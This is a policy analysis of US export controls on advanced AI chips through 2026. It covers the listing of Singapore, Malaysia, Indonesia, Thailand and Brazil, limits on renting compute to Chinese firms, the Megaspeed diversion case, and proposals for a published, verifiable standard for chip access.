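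BIS had promised to replace the Diffusion Rule but had not fully worked out the new system, according to Morrison Foerster. A government in Southeast Asia could therefore keep importing chips for the time being, without knowing what it would have to do to retain access.

### China gets published conditions

The first major change outside the Gulf came in January 2026, when BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review for buyers in China. It applied to chips with a total processing performance below 21,000, including Nvidia's H200 (about 15,800) but not the newer B200.

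Under BIS's conditions, the buyer must screen its customers to keep prohibited users from reaching the chips remotely, and an independent laboratory must test every shipment before it leaves the United States. Applicants must also give BIS a list of remote users from China, Russia and six other places. For any given product, exporters can send China at most half as much computing power as they sell to US customers. If Nvidia sells 400,000 H200s at home, it can sell up to 200,000 in China.

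A company can work out most of what it has to do from these conditions. The criteria for the Diffusion Rule's top tier gave governments less guidance. But meeting the conditions does not guarantee a licence, because BIS and other agencies still decide on each application.

None of the conditions requires the Chinese government to change its policies. When President Trump announced in December 2025 that he would allow the sales, he also said the US government would receive 25% of the proceeds. China, the main target of the controls, therefore gained conditional access to better chips while most other governments were still waiting to learn their terms.

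### The March 2026 draft

In March 2026 the administration drafted a rule for the rest of the world. Officials would have reviewed larger orders more closely, and orders above 200,000 chips would have required matching investment in the United States. The rule would have extended part of the UAE's bargain to any large buyer.

A buyer of 200,000 chips would have had to make a matching investment of about $16 billion. This assumes that each chip needs 2 kilowatts, including cooling, for a total of 400 megawatts, and that each megawatt costs $40 million, the illustrative figure used earlier for the UAE's terms. A buyer of 190,000 chips would have owed nothing, so buyers near the threshold would have had good reason to order slightly fewer chips or split their orders.

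Still, a buyer can count order size and investment, so a ministry could have learned more from the draft than from the Diffusion Rule about what large-scale access would require. The draft would, however, have favoured buyers with plenty of capital over those with good security. The administration withdrew it within weeks, before it could influence anyone.

### Licences for five countries

BIS released the November 2026 rule on 16 November, three days before it took effect. BIS said in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule. (US agencies now call AI "super intelligence" under an executive order.) In Stan's *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026), a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said they had never seen another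 body write a BIS rule. This made it less clear to outside governments whom they needed to convince.

The November 2026 rule rescinded most of the Diffusion Rule, restored the destination lists from before 2025, and added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the text of the rule, cites a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" for all five. For buyers in those countries, the rule means paperwork, delay and possible refusal.

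Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States do not need this licence if the exporter files the required reports, which Stan says are monthly. The Straits Times' *US to curb China’s access to AI chips* (2026) reports that companies in the five countries must apply for licences but does not mention this exemption.

The table shows how the rule applies to a data centre in Malaysia, with a Polish one for comparison.

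| Owner and location of the data centre | Licence to import advanced chips? | Licence to serve Chinese companies on a large scale? |
|---|---|---|
| American company in Malaysia | No, with reporting | Yes |
| Malaysian company with an American parent | No, with reporting | Yes |
| Malaysian company | Yes | Yes |
| Japanese company in Malaysia | Yes | Yes |
| Chinese company in Malaysia | Yes, as before | Yes |
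| Polish company in Poland | No | Yes |

The Japanese company needs a licence even though Japan is a close US ally and was in the top tier of the Diffusion Rule. BIS may have good reasons to treat American companies differently, because US authorities can inspect and punish them more easily. But the Malaysian government cannot give a Malaysian company an American parent. The company's owners now have a commercial reason to consider selling it to an American buyer, much as G42's owners do.

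The exclusion limits the damage to the listed countries' data centre industries, but it also weakens the pressure on their governments by leaving them much less to gain from reform. Suppose unrestricted access is worth 100 to a country, and stricter enforcement would raise its chance of getting that access from 5% to 95% but place a burden of 20 on its government. The expected benefit of enforcement is then 90. If American companies, which are exempt anyway, account for 70 of the 100, the government can affect only the remaining 30. The expected benefit falls to 27, while the burden is still 20.

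### Renting chips to Chinese companies

The other main part of the November 2026 rule applies worldwide and closes much of the gap that BIS left open in 2009. Exporters now need a licence if they know the chips are for a data centre that will supply more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China or another arms-embargoed country. BIS reviews these applications case by case.

Twelve million TPP is about 760 H100s or 330 B200s. A data centre in Thailand with 10,000 H100s could rent 700 of them to a Chinese company, supplying about 11 million TPP, and stay under the limit. If it rented out 800, or about 12.6 million TPP, it would need a licence, even if the other 9,200 served local customers.

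The threshold is very low for a rule that BIS justifies partly by the danger of training advanced models. At 40% of peak speed, 760 H100s would need more than ten years to perform the 10²⁶ operations that the Diffusion Rule used to identify the most advanced models. But BIS also wants to stop Chinese companies from running powerful models remotely, and a low limit makes it harder to assemble a large cluster from small rentals.

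Operators cannot avoid the limit by dividing the work between connected buildings. Morrison Foerster explains that BIS adds together the computing power of "linked data centers", which share resources and work as a unit. Two linked sites that each rent 500 H100s to Chinese companies together supply nearly 16 million TPP. Ten unconnected sites could presumably each rent out 700 H100s, but a customer would struggle to train one large model across them, and connecting them would probably make them count as linked.

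The control also applies to chips already outside the United States. If a data centre bought its chips for local customers and later starts serving Chinese customers above the limit, it needs a licence for the change. Operators that were already doing so have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Recommendation systems, such as those that online shops use to suggest products, are exempt.

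Some of these operators had relied on BIS's published view that renting out computing power was not an export. Morrison Foerster calls several of BIS's statements about the legal status of such earlier arrangements "contestable". Whatever the law turns out to be, an operator that built a data centre for Chinese customers under the old view could lose that business in three months. Companies will probably consider this before making expensive investments based on BIS guidance.

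The data centre control is closer to a published standard than the list of five countries is. An operator in any country can calculate its TPP, check who owns its customers and stay below 12 million, regardless of its government's relations with Washington.

### Is there a way off the list?

The Commerce Secretary can add any country to the list of five after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. In its summary of the rule, BIS describes no way for a country to leave the list, such as by staying under a maximum rate of diversion, setting up a required inspection system or passing a review on a set date. Morrison Foerster also lists no such route among the rule's main changes.

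Governments can still submit public comments to BIS until 19 January 2027, and BIS could change an interim rule in response. They can also negotiate privately, as the UAE did. But a finance minister cannot look up the standard and calculate the cost of meeting it.

The penalties for getting worse are more explicit. BIS says it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" of the rule. It may respond with import restrictions, further licence requirements or a lower status in the export control system. It may also put foreign companies on the Entity List, which bars them from receiving American goods without a licence. These possible penalties still give a listed country some reason to cooperate. But BIS does not define toleration, so a government that investigates a suspected smuggler and finds too little evidence to charge anyone might not know whether that counts.

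### What signing Pax Silica brings

Pax Silica is a declaration on the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Its signatories promise to work together on these supply chains and to protect sensitive technology from countries of concern. The first seven, in December 2025, were the United States, Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom. By August 2026 there were 25 signatories.

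The State Department presents the declaration, which is not a treaty, as a partnership of trusted countries. Unlike a climate club with a minimum carbon price, it sets no measurable threshold that would entitle a country to sign. In practice a new signatory needs Washington's agreement, so admission is selective, though the group has grown quickly.

Signing the Pax Silica declaration does not give a country access to chips. Singapore was among the first to sign, and eleven months later BIS added it to the list of risky destinations. The exclusion in the November 2026 rule covers US companies but does not mention companies from other Pax Silica countries.

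The UAE signed the declaration in January 2026, a month after Singapore, and gained licence-free access for named companies that July. Both countries signed, so signing cannot explain why the UAE moved up while Singapore moved down. The UAE's investments, security measures and military help are more likely reasons for its better treatment.

Pax Silica may bring other benefits, such as joint projects or earlier warning of US policy, and it requires little of its signatories. The G7's Climate Club also grew fast while requiring little of its members. A government that signed Pax Silica hoping to secure its chip supply would have misjudged the declaration's purpose, although US officials had given it few better ways to show that it was trustworthy.

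### The Megaspeed case

Much of the public evidence about diversion through Southeast Asia concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud computing company. It allegedly channelled more than $7.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to Chinese companies through its subsidiaries in the region, according to *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* (Ang, 2026). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. At an illustrative $40,000 a chip, the alleged shipments would total nearly 190,000 chips, almost four times the Diffusion Rule's default cap per country.

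The US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, after detecting suspicious activity through its monitoring. According to the official account in The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026), investigators asked Nvidia in May 2025 for records of its sales to the company. In June, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and US agents inspected Megaspeed's premises with Singaporean officials and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department later took the lead in a criminal investigation.

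A *New York Times* report, quoted at length in Slashdot's *Commerce Dept. Chip Inquiry Was Halted After Nvidia Intervention* (2026), describes a less orderly transfer. Nvidia's general counsel emailed the Commerce investigators to ask about the case and said a senior Commerce official had given him permission to do so. Some agents thought this could taint the investigation, and officials moved it to the Justice Department to protect it.

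The case became a political crisis in November 2026. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November after admitting an affair with a former Megaspeed executive whom some US authorities suspected of links to Chinese espionage. Beijing denies that she is a spy. BIS released its new rule on 16 November. The Straits Times reports that the Commerce Department was rushing to show it was acting against chip smuggling, after press reports that it had ignored the problem.

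Megaspeed was probably not the only channel. *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* (Yang, 2026) reports on restricted buyers inside China. Such evidence shows that the controls leaked, but on its own it does not show which country the chips passed through or whether officials there could have stopped them.

### What the listed governments had done

Singapore had cooperated in practical ways as well as diplomatic ones. It took part in the joint inspection of Megaspeed, and its police investigated whether the company's former chief executive had made false declarations about server purchases. They found insufficient evidence of that offence but warned her for knowingly giving inaccurate information that played down her role, and the government barred her from returning. Investigations into Megaspeed and six other people continue.

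After the listing, a Singapore government spokesperson said the country was a trusted business hub under the rule of law and did not condone companies that used their association with it to break other countries' laws. The government said it was going through the details of the rule with US officials and helping affected companies. The Straits Times reports that the government also agreed to keep discussing Megaspeed with Washington.

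In July 2025 Malaysia began to require a permit for exporting American AI chips or moving them through the country. Bloomberg had reported earlier that month that US officials were planning to restrict chip sales to Malaysia and Thailand, so the threat of restrictions seems to have hastened the change. Entry rules are supposed to produce this kind of response.

The permit rule helps against traders who declare their shipments or fear a customs check, but smugglers can evade it by mislabelling the goods. It did not stop Chinese companies from renting chips that stayed in Malaysia, which US law also allowed at the time. On 13 November 2026, sixteen months after the rule began, Malaysia's trade ministry said it was still checking with customs whether imported chips had been re-exported and, if so, whether legally. A permit system that worked well should have made this easier to establish.

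Indonesian officials raided the offices of Megaspeed's local subsidiary earlier in 2026, as part of an inquiry requested by the FBI. They found empty server racks, which suggests that the chips had never been installed there, Ang reports. Indonesia's cooperation helped US investigators discover that the chips were missing, but only after someone had presumably sent them elsewhere. The Indonesian government responded to the new rule by asking industry how it would affect operations and investment in data centres.

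The day after BIS released the rule, Thailand's vice minister for commerce said the country had prepared for it, did not want to become a hub for moving chips from the United States to China, and would examine data centres more closely. This suggests that being listed can itself prompt a government to act, although it is far too early to tell whether Thailand will follow through.

Brazil is the hardest of the five to explain from public evidence. It is far from the Southeast Asian routes in the Megaspeed case, and BIS groups it with the other four in its summary without citing any incident there. BIS may have confidential evidence, but without seeing it, Brazilian officials would not know what to fix.

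### Did the listing punish weak enforcement?

On one reading, BIS treated the five countries according to their record on enforcement. Signing declarations and passing permit rules did not keep chips away from China. If Megaspeed moved billions of dollars' worth of chips through the region, then customs officers, company registrars and police there missed it for a long time. Losing track of 10,000 chips endangers US security just as much when the country meant well as when it was careless. On this view, cooperation was never the standard, so the US did not break a promise to Singapore and Malaysia.

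This explanation fits the evidence for Singapore, Malaysia and Indonesia fairly well. It also accounts for why the rule refers to the risk of diversion rather than to a government's intentions.

But the amount of diversion is a poor measure of enforcement, because it also depends on how much trade a country handles. Suppose a large hub receives 500,000 chips and loses 2% of them, while a smaller importer receives 20,000 and loses 10%. The hub loses 10,000 chips and the importer 2,000, even though the hub's controls work better. A list based on total losses would include the hub and might leave out the importer. Singapore is one of the world's busiest trading centres, so part of its risk comes from its trade volume and would remain even if it enforced its rules very well.

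American enforcement was also weak. Commerce had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024, and Nvidia did not put the company on its no-sell list until June 2025. The United States had legal power over Nvidia, whereas Singapore's police could act only on offences under Singaporean law. Megaspeed's former chief executive was suspected of making false declarations, not of breaking US export rules. If the burden is meant to reflect who failed to enforce the rules, putting all of it on the countries that the chips passed through seems hard to justify.

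The timing also counts against a simple link between conduct and listing. The joint inspection took place in June 2025, and US officials presumably had most of the information they needed about Singapore soon afterwards. They listed Singapore seventeen months later, within days of a scandal that embarrassed the Commerce Department. Pressure in Washington probably explains when BIS acted, though the diversion evidence may still partly explain which countries it chose.

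Malaysia's cooperation may have earned it a delay. The restrictions that Bloomberg reported in July 2025 did not arrive until November 2026, so Malaysian companies had sixteen more months to buy chips without licences. But Thailand was part of the same reported plan and got the same delay, so Malaysia's permit rule is less likely to have been the reason, unless Thailand had offered something in private.

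Cooperation might also affect licensing, because officials can treat applications from two listed countries very differently. They might approve most orders from Singapore within weeks and leave those from elsewhere waiting. Records of approval rates and waiting times would show whether joint inspections and raids help a country's applicants. A decision to remove one country from the list while keeping the others would also show whether cooperation helps, particularly if BIS explained what that country had done.

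## Could AI chips be allocated by a published standard open to any country?

US export law already exempts some countries from controls on quantum computers and chip-making equipment because they have adopted similar controls. These exemptions do not cover AI chips, but they show how the United States might run a published standard.

### Exemptions for countries with matching controls

In September 2024 BIS began to require licences for exporting certain quantum, chip-making and 3D-printing technology to any country. It also created License Exception IEC (Implemented Export Controls), which waives this requirement for exports to countries that control the same items. Under BIS's *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024), a country's controls must use equivalent technical thresholds and "substantially align" with American ones.

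A government first writes the thresholds into its own law. BIS then judges whether they match and, if so, adds the country to a table on its website. BIS's explanation of the exception gives no deadline for this judgement and no right of appeal. But the thresholds are public, so a government can see what it has to copy. When BIS announced the exception, it expected more countries to adopt similar controls soon.

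The table, BIS's *License Exception Implemented Export Controls (IEC) Eligible Items and Destinations* (2024), lists Australia, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United Kingdom. BIS added Denmark and Finland on 17 September 2024, eleven days after the rule took effect, and had not revised the table again by November 2025.

All ten are close US allies, which did not surprise the lawyers who wrote ArentFox Schiff's *Qualms About Quantum*. But alliance with the US does not explain which items each country qualifies for, because BIS grants the exemption item by item. Italy, Finland and the United Kingdom qualify for everything in the table, while Germany and Spain qualify for quantum computers but not for 3D printers. BIS therefore seems to check which items each ally actually controls. The first members also had a head start, since BIS wrote the controls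 after long talks with its partners. The table includes no non-allies, so it is unclear how BIS would treat one that copied the thresholds.

The reward is small for allies because BIS would presumably have approved most of their licences anyway. BIS's *Updated License Exception Implemented Export Controls (IEC) Eligible Items and Destinations* (2024) recorded the changes for Denmark, Finland and Japan and estimated that these would save exporters about 50 submissions. A country whose applications BIS reviews case by case would gain more.

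A second exemption dates from December 2024, when BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) tightened controls on chip-making equipment, including some made abroad. According to Blank Rome (2024), a law firm, foreign exporters can escape the new requirements if BIS names their country in an annex or if the country has controls on the item "equivalent" to American ones. The second route works a little like CBAM's deduction, because a country can spare its companies the foreign rule by applying its own.

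BIS's *Supplement No. 4 to Part 742* (2024) lists 33 countries. They include Poland, Portugal and Switzerland, which the Diffusion Rule left out of its top tier a month later, but not South Korea or Taiwan, which the rule put in that tier. These five governments could not have told from the two lists whether Washington trusted their export controls.

### What a standard for chips could test

A workable standard for AI chips would have to require matching laws and also test whether officials and companies enforce the controls, because smugglers break the laws. The table sets out one possible version, with illustrative limits.

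| Requirement | What could be observed | Who would observe it | What would count as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| National export controls | A licence requirement for re-exporting listed chips | BIS or a joint panel, from published law | No update within six months of a change in the chip thresholds |
| Customs checks | Imports, re-exports and installed chips, matched by serial number | Customs officers, using chip makers' sales records | More than 1% of chips unexplained after 60 days |
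| Screening of data centre customers | Each large customer's ultimate owner and total rented computing power | Data centres, reporting to a national regulator | An unidentified owner, or a restricted customer above the limit |
| Inspections | Whether chips are where their owner says | Outside inspectors with local officials | The government blocks a visit or delays it by more than 14 days |
| Penalties | Investigations, seizures and fines | Courts and regulators, with published records | No investigation within 90 days of credible evidence |

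The customs test mainly compares the number of chips that should be in a country with the number their owners can account for. If a country imports 100,000 chips, legally re-exports 10,000 and sends 5,000 back to the manufacturer, 85,000 should remain. If data centres and other owners can account for only 80,000, officials have to explain the other 5,000. This requires a register of individual chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes such a register as a first step, followed by records of each change of owner and random audits.

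Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every chip. Suppose 5% of a data centre's chips are missing. If inspectors pick 60 serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips, they have about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. To detect a 1% loss with the same confidence, they would need to check about 300. These sample sizes are roughly the same for a site with 10,000 chips and one with 100,000. The method fails if the operator can fake serial numbers or borrow chips from another site for the day. To prevent borrowing, inspectors would have to visit related sites at the same time.

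BIS keeps an Unverified List of foreign companies whose reliability US officials could not confirm. It already distinguishes between some kinds of failed inspection: a check can fail because nobody can find the company at its address, or because the host government does not arrange the visit. Only the second is clearly the government's fault. Two of eight companies that BIS added to the list in October 2024 were in Germany, so even a close ally with strong controls has companies that US officials cannot verify.

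Customer screening needs someone to add up what each customer rents across data centres. BIS now requires data centres to check their customers for direct and indirect Chinese ownership, but its limit on renting to Chinese companies applies to each data centre or linked group. If a Chinese company stayed below the limit at ten unconnected data centres, only a regulator that received all ten reports would see its total. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider keeping the computing power they sell to Chinese customers separate from the rest, which would also make that computing power easier to inspect.

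Penalties have to outweigh the profits from smuggling. If a trader makes $3 million on a shipment and has a 10% chance of being caught, a fine below $30 million leaves smuggling profitable on average. The United States can punish foreign companies without their governments' help. BIS (2025) put an Indian company, AR Sales, on the Entity List for diverting American goods to Russia and evading inspections. But a listed trader may start again under another name, and only the local government can search its warehouse or arrest its owner.

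### Certifying countries or data centres

A data centre is easier to certify than a country. Inspectors can count its chips and read its customer records, and a well-run site need not lose access to chips because another company in the same country is smuggling them. The validated end user programme already works this way. But only a government can give inspectors a legal right of entry or prosecute a customer that lied about its owners.

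For other goods, US export law relies on both promises from companies and approvals from foreign governments. Under License Exception STA, BIS requires companies in trusted countries to sign a statement before they receive a shipment. They promise not to pass the goods to prohibited users, to hand over their records and, for some military and space goods, to allow US inspections. Another exception lets companies in partner countries re-export certain goods if their own government has authorised the shipment.

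A chip standard could certify both data centres and countries, letting a certified data centre buy chips in any eligible country, and more of them if the country is certified too. Country certification would have to add enough access to justify the government's effort. Suppose full access is worth 100 to a country, certification would raise its chance of getting the government-dependent part by 90 percentage points, and better enforcement costs the government 20. If companies can get 85 of the 100 by themselves, the government's expected benefit is 13.5, which is less than its cost. If they can get only 60, the expected benefit is 36. The effort is worthwhile if more than about 22 of the 100 depends on the government.

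This arrangement would still punish careful companies for their government's failures, though less than a country-wide licence requirement does. It would also give these companies a reason to lobby for better customs checks.

### When a new member makes others less safe

Everyone benefits when a new climate club member cuts its emissions, but a country that receives AI chips may weaken the supplier's lead or leak chips to a rival. Economists' membership models suggest that insiders may need a right to refuse applicants whose entry would harm them, which gives suppliers a serious reason to prefer deciding case by case over following a published standard.

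Better controls may not reduce the number of chips smuggled if meeting the standard also lets a country buy more. Suppose a country buys 20,000 chips a year and smugglers divert 5% of them. After it meets the standard, it buys 100,000 a year and smugglers divert 1%. Smugglers get 1,000 chips a year in both cases.

The supplier could respond by tying each country's quota to its record of losses. If it accepts an expected loss of at most 500 chips a year per country, a country that loses 1% of its chips could buy 50,000, and one that loses 0.5% could buy 100,000. A government could then calculate how many more chips it could buy by reducing its losses. Small countries would probably never reach their quotas, but large hubs would have a strong reason to improve.

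A quota based on leaks would not stop an honest country from using its chips to catch up with the supplier. To limit this, the supplier could publish a maximum size for any one cluster outside its own territory. It would have to revise the limit as AI advances, and officials would want to do so quickly. Suppliers would therefore keep considerable discretion over how many chips they sell, even if a published standard determined who could buy them.

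### Diversion is harder to see than a carbon price

Other governments can read a carbon tax in a published law, even if free permits and rebates make the true price harder to calculate. Chip smuggling is harder to observe because smugglers conceal it. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a US case in which a network used false shipping papers to smuggle at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. At $40,000 a chip, that is about 4,000 chips.

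Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that export controls assume officials can detect diversion after a sale, but do not give them the means. Ansari rates 20 technical methods by how ready they are. Cloud companies' billing records and electricity meters are usable now. Software has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy in data centres that cooperate, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators trying to disguise their work. The software also identifies only the kind of work, not the customer.

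Meters built into the chips would be harder to evade, but no version yet exists that governments could rely on. Ansari cites estimates of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for wide deployment. If work had started in April 2026, when Ansari's paper came out, the meters would come into wide use between late 2031 and 2034. Until then, a standard would depend mainly on paperwork and inspections.

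Poor information is a problem for discretionary licensing too. An official who reviews each application is no better able to detect smuggled chips, but can act on a suspicion or on secret intelligence. A published standard could also let the supplier suspend access temporarily, for example for 90 days, after which it would have to show its evidence to a panel with security clearance or restore access. Intelligence agencies might resist this because the panel's foreign members could learn how the agencies got the information.

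### Passing the test on paper

A government could copy US export law, hire inspectors and quietly tell them not to inspect thoroughly. The IEC exception offers little protection against this, because BIS compares the controls countries have adopted, not how well they enforce them.

Inspectors could make the test harder to game by imitating smugglers. They might set up a shell company with a hidden Chinese owner and try to rent 1,000 H100s, or ship a crate of chips labelled as ordinary computer parts. If customs officers and data centres stopped eight of ten attempts, that would be better evidence of effective controls than a well-drafted law. Governments would have to consent in advance without knowing when the attempts would happen, and some would refuse. Ten attempts are also too few to tell a good system from a lucky one, so inspectors would need to repeat them over several years.

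Some evasion would still fall outside the written rules. The standard could include a general ban on arrangements designed to defeat its purpose, but somebody would have to decide which arrangements the ban covered. Requiring written reasons and allowing appeals would limit that discretion.

### Would the standard have to admit China?

An open standard would have to admit any country that met it, including a rival. But US chip controls are largely meant to keep advanced computing away from Chinese companies, so China could not meet a standard that required countries to screen customers for the same purpose.

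The supplier could explicitly exclude countries under a US arms embargo. The standard would then not be open to every country, and China would have no reason to change its policies to meet it, but Malaysia or Brazil could still rely on it. An explicit exclusion would be more honest than the planned US–EU steel arrangement, which would have kept China out through conditions on its economic system. It would also let the supplier use the other conditions to measure diversion.

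The United States could also keep separate terms for a rival like China while giving other countries automatic access once they qualified. BIS's January 2026 conditions for selling H200s to Chinese buyers limit how powerful the chips can be and how many can be sold, and officials still decide on each licence.

### How India got past a published condition

Suppliers can also break their own standard by waiving it for a friendly country, as the Nuclear Suppliers Group did for India. Supplier countries formed the group after India tested a nuclear device in 1974 with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. In 1992 its members agreed to sell reactors and fuel only to countries that accepted international inspection of all their nuclear facilities, with an exception for the five nuclear-weapon states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises. India, which was developing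 nuclear weapons outside the treaty, refused to accept such inspections.

In September 2008 the group waived the condition for India. The United States had pressed for the waiver as part of a closer partnership with India. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand had objections, and any of them could have blocked the decision, but none did.

India made real concessions when it agreed to separate its civilian nuclear facilities from its military ones, open the civilian ones to inspection and continue its moratorium on nuclear tests. India was too important to ignore, so supporters of the waiver could reasonably make the bargaining argument for discretion, that inspecting more Indian reactors was better than insisting on a condition India would never meet.

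Pakistan, which had also tested nuclear weapons outside the treaty, sought similar treatment and did not get it. Suppliers had a good reason to refuse, because the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan had sold nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. But the group had not published criteria that India met and Pakistan did not, so Pakistan could not tell what it would have to do to get the same exception.

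The waiver also meant that India could buy reactors on easier terms than countries such as Argentina, Brazil and South Africa, which had accepted full inspection in the 1990s. It showed that a large country with powerful allies might get access without accepting full inspection, which gives similar countries less reason to comply. No country appears to have given up full inspection in response, so the damage may have been limited. Most countries had no weapons programme to protect, so they gave up little by complying.

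The United States could waive a chip standard more easily than the nuclear suppliers waived theirs, because it would not need the consent of dozens of other governments. As a safeguard, it could promise to offer the terms of any waiver to every country in the same position, much as the EU promised India under CBAM. Such a clause would make it harder to favour a single country, and a US president might refuse it for that reason.

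### Proposals for rule-based access

In February 2025, Microsoft proposed dropping the country caps but keeping the security standards for data centres. This would have been the simplest reform because BIS had already written the standards, but it would have given governments little reason to improve their own controls.

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 aimed to export American AI technology to "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance" (quoted by the law firm Miller & Chevalier, 2026), but it left the US government to decide which countries had joined. A country could not check for itself whether it qualified, because willingness cannot be measured against a threshold.

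BIS then tried to replace the Diffusion Rule with what it called a "more streamlined framework" for deploying American AI securely abroad. On 26 February 2026, it sent a final rule to the White House office that reviews regulations, then withdrew it on 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). This was presumably the draft that tied the largest chip orders to investment in the United States.

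Before the Diffusion Rule, Belfield proposed an International AI Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. The agency would certify countries' regulation of advanced AI, and only certified countries could import the best chips. Belfield argues that chips suit this approach even better than nuclear goods do. Many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

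An outside agency would make it harder for one government to favour its friends. It would also require the United States to give up control over a technology it considers vital to its security, and Belfield accepts that building such institutions could take decades. Ansari warns that the concentration the plan depends on may not last that long. Belfield's condition also serves a different purpose from a test for diversion. A country could regulate its AI companies well but have very weak customs checks, so a single certificate for both would not show which problem remained.

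Gomes also favours a body like the IAEA, supported by security features inside the chips. Gomes argues that restrictions without a supervised alternative push buyers toward smuggling and unmonitored computing. The $160 million smuggling case fits this argument but does not prove it. Legal sales to more countries would satisfy some buyers but also give smugglers more places to get chips, and buyers in China would still face restrictions and pay a premium.

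A more modest proposal is to make access harder to withdraw. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, describe how the US Commerce Department told Anthropic in June 2026 to get licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic had no quick way to tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off worldwide, which cut off companies and public bodies in allied countries without notice. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that governments negotiate guarantees of access in advance.

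The same idea would make a chip standard worth more to the countries that met it. In the earlier example, a benefit of 20 a year for five years was worth 38.75 when a country had a 50% chance of losing it before each later year. If a guarantee cut that chance to 10%, the benefit would be worth about 82. The United States could promise a year's notice before withdrawing access, with an exception for proven diversion. Binding a later administration to that promise would be harder, since BIS can change its regulations without a vote in Congress.
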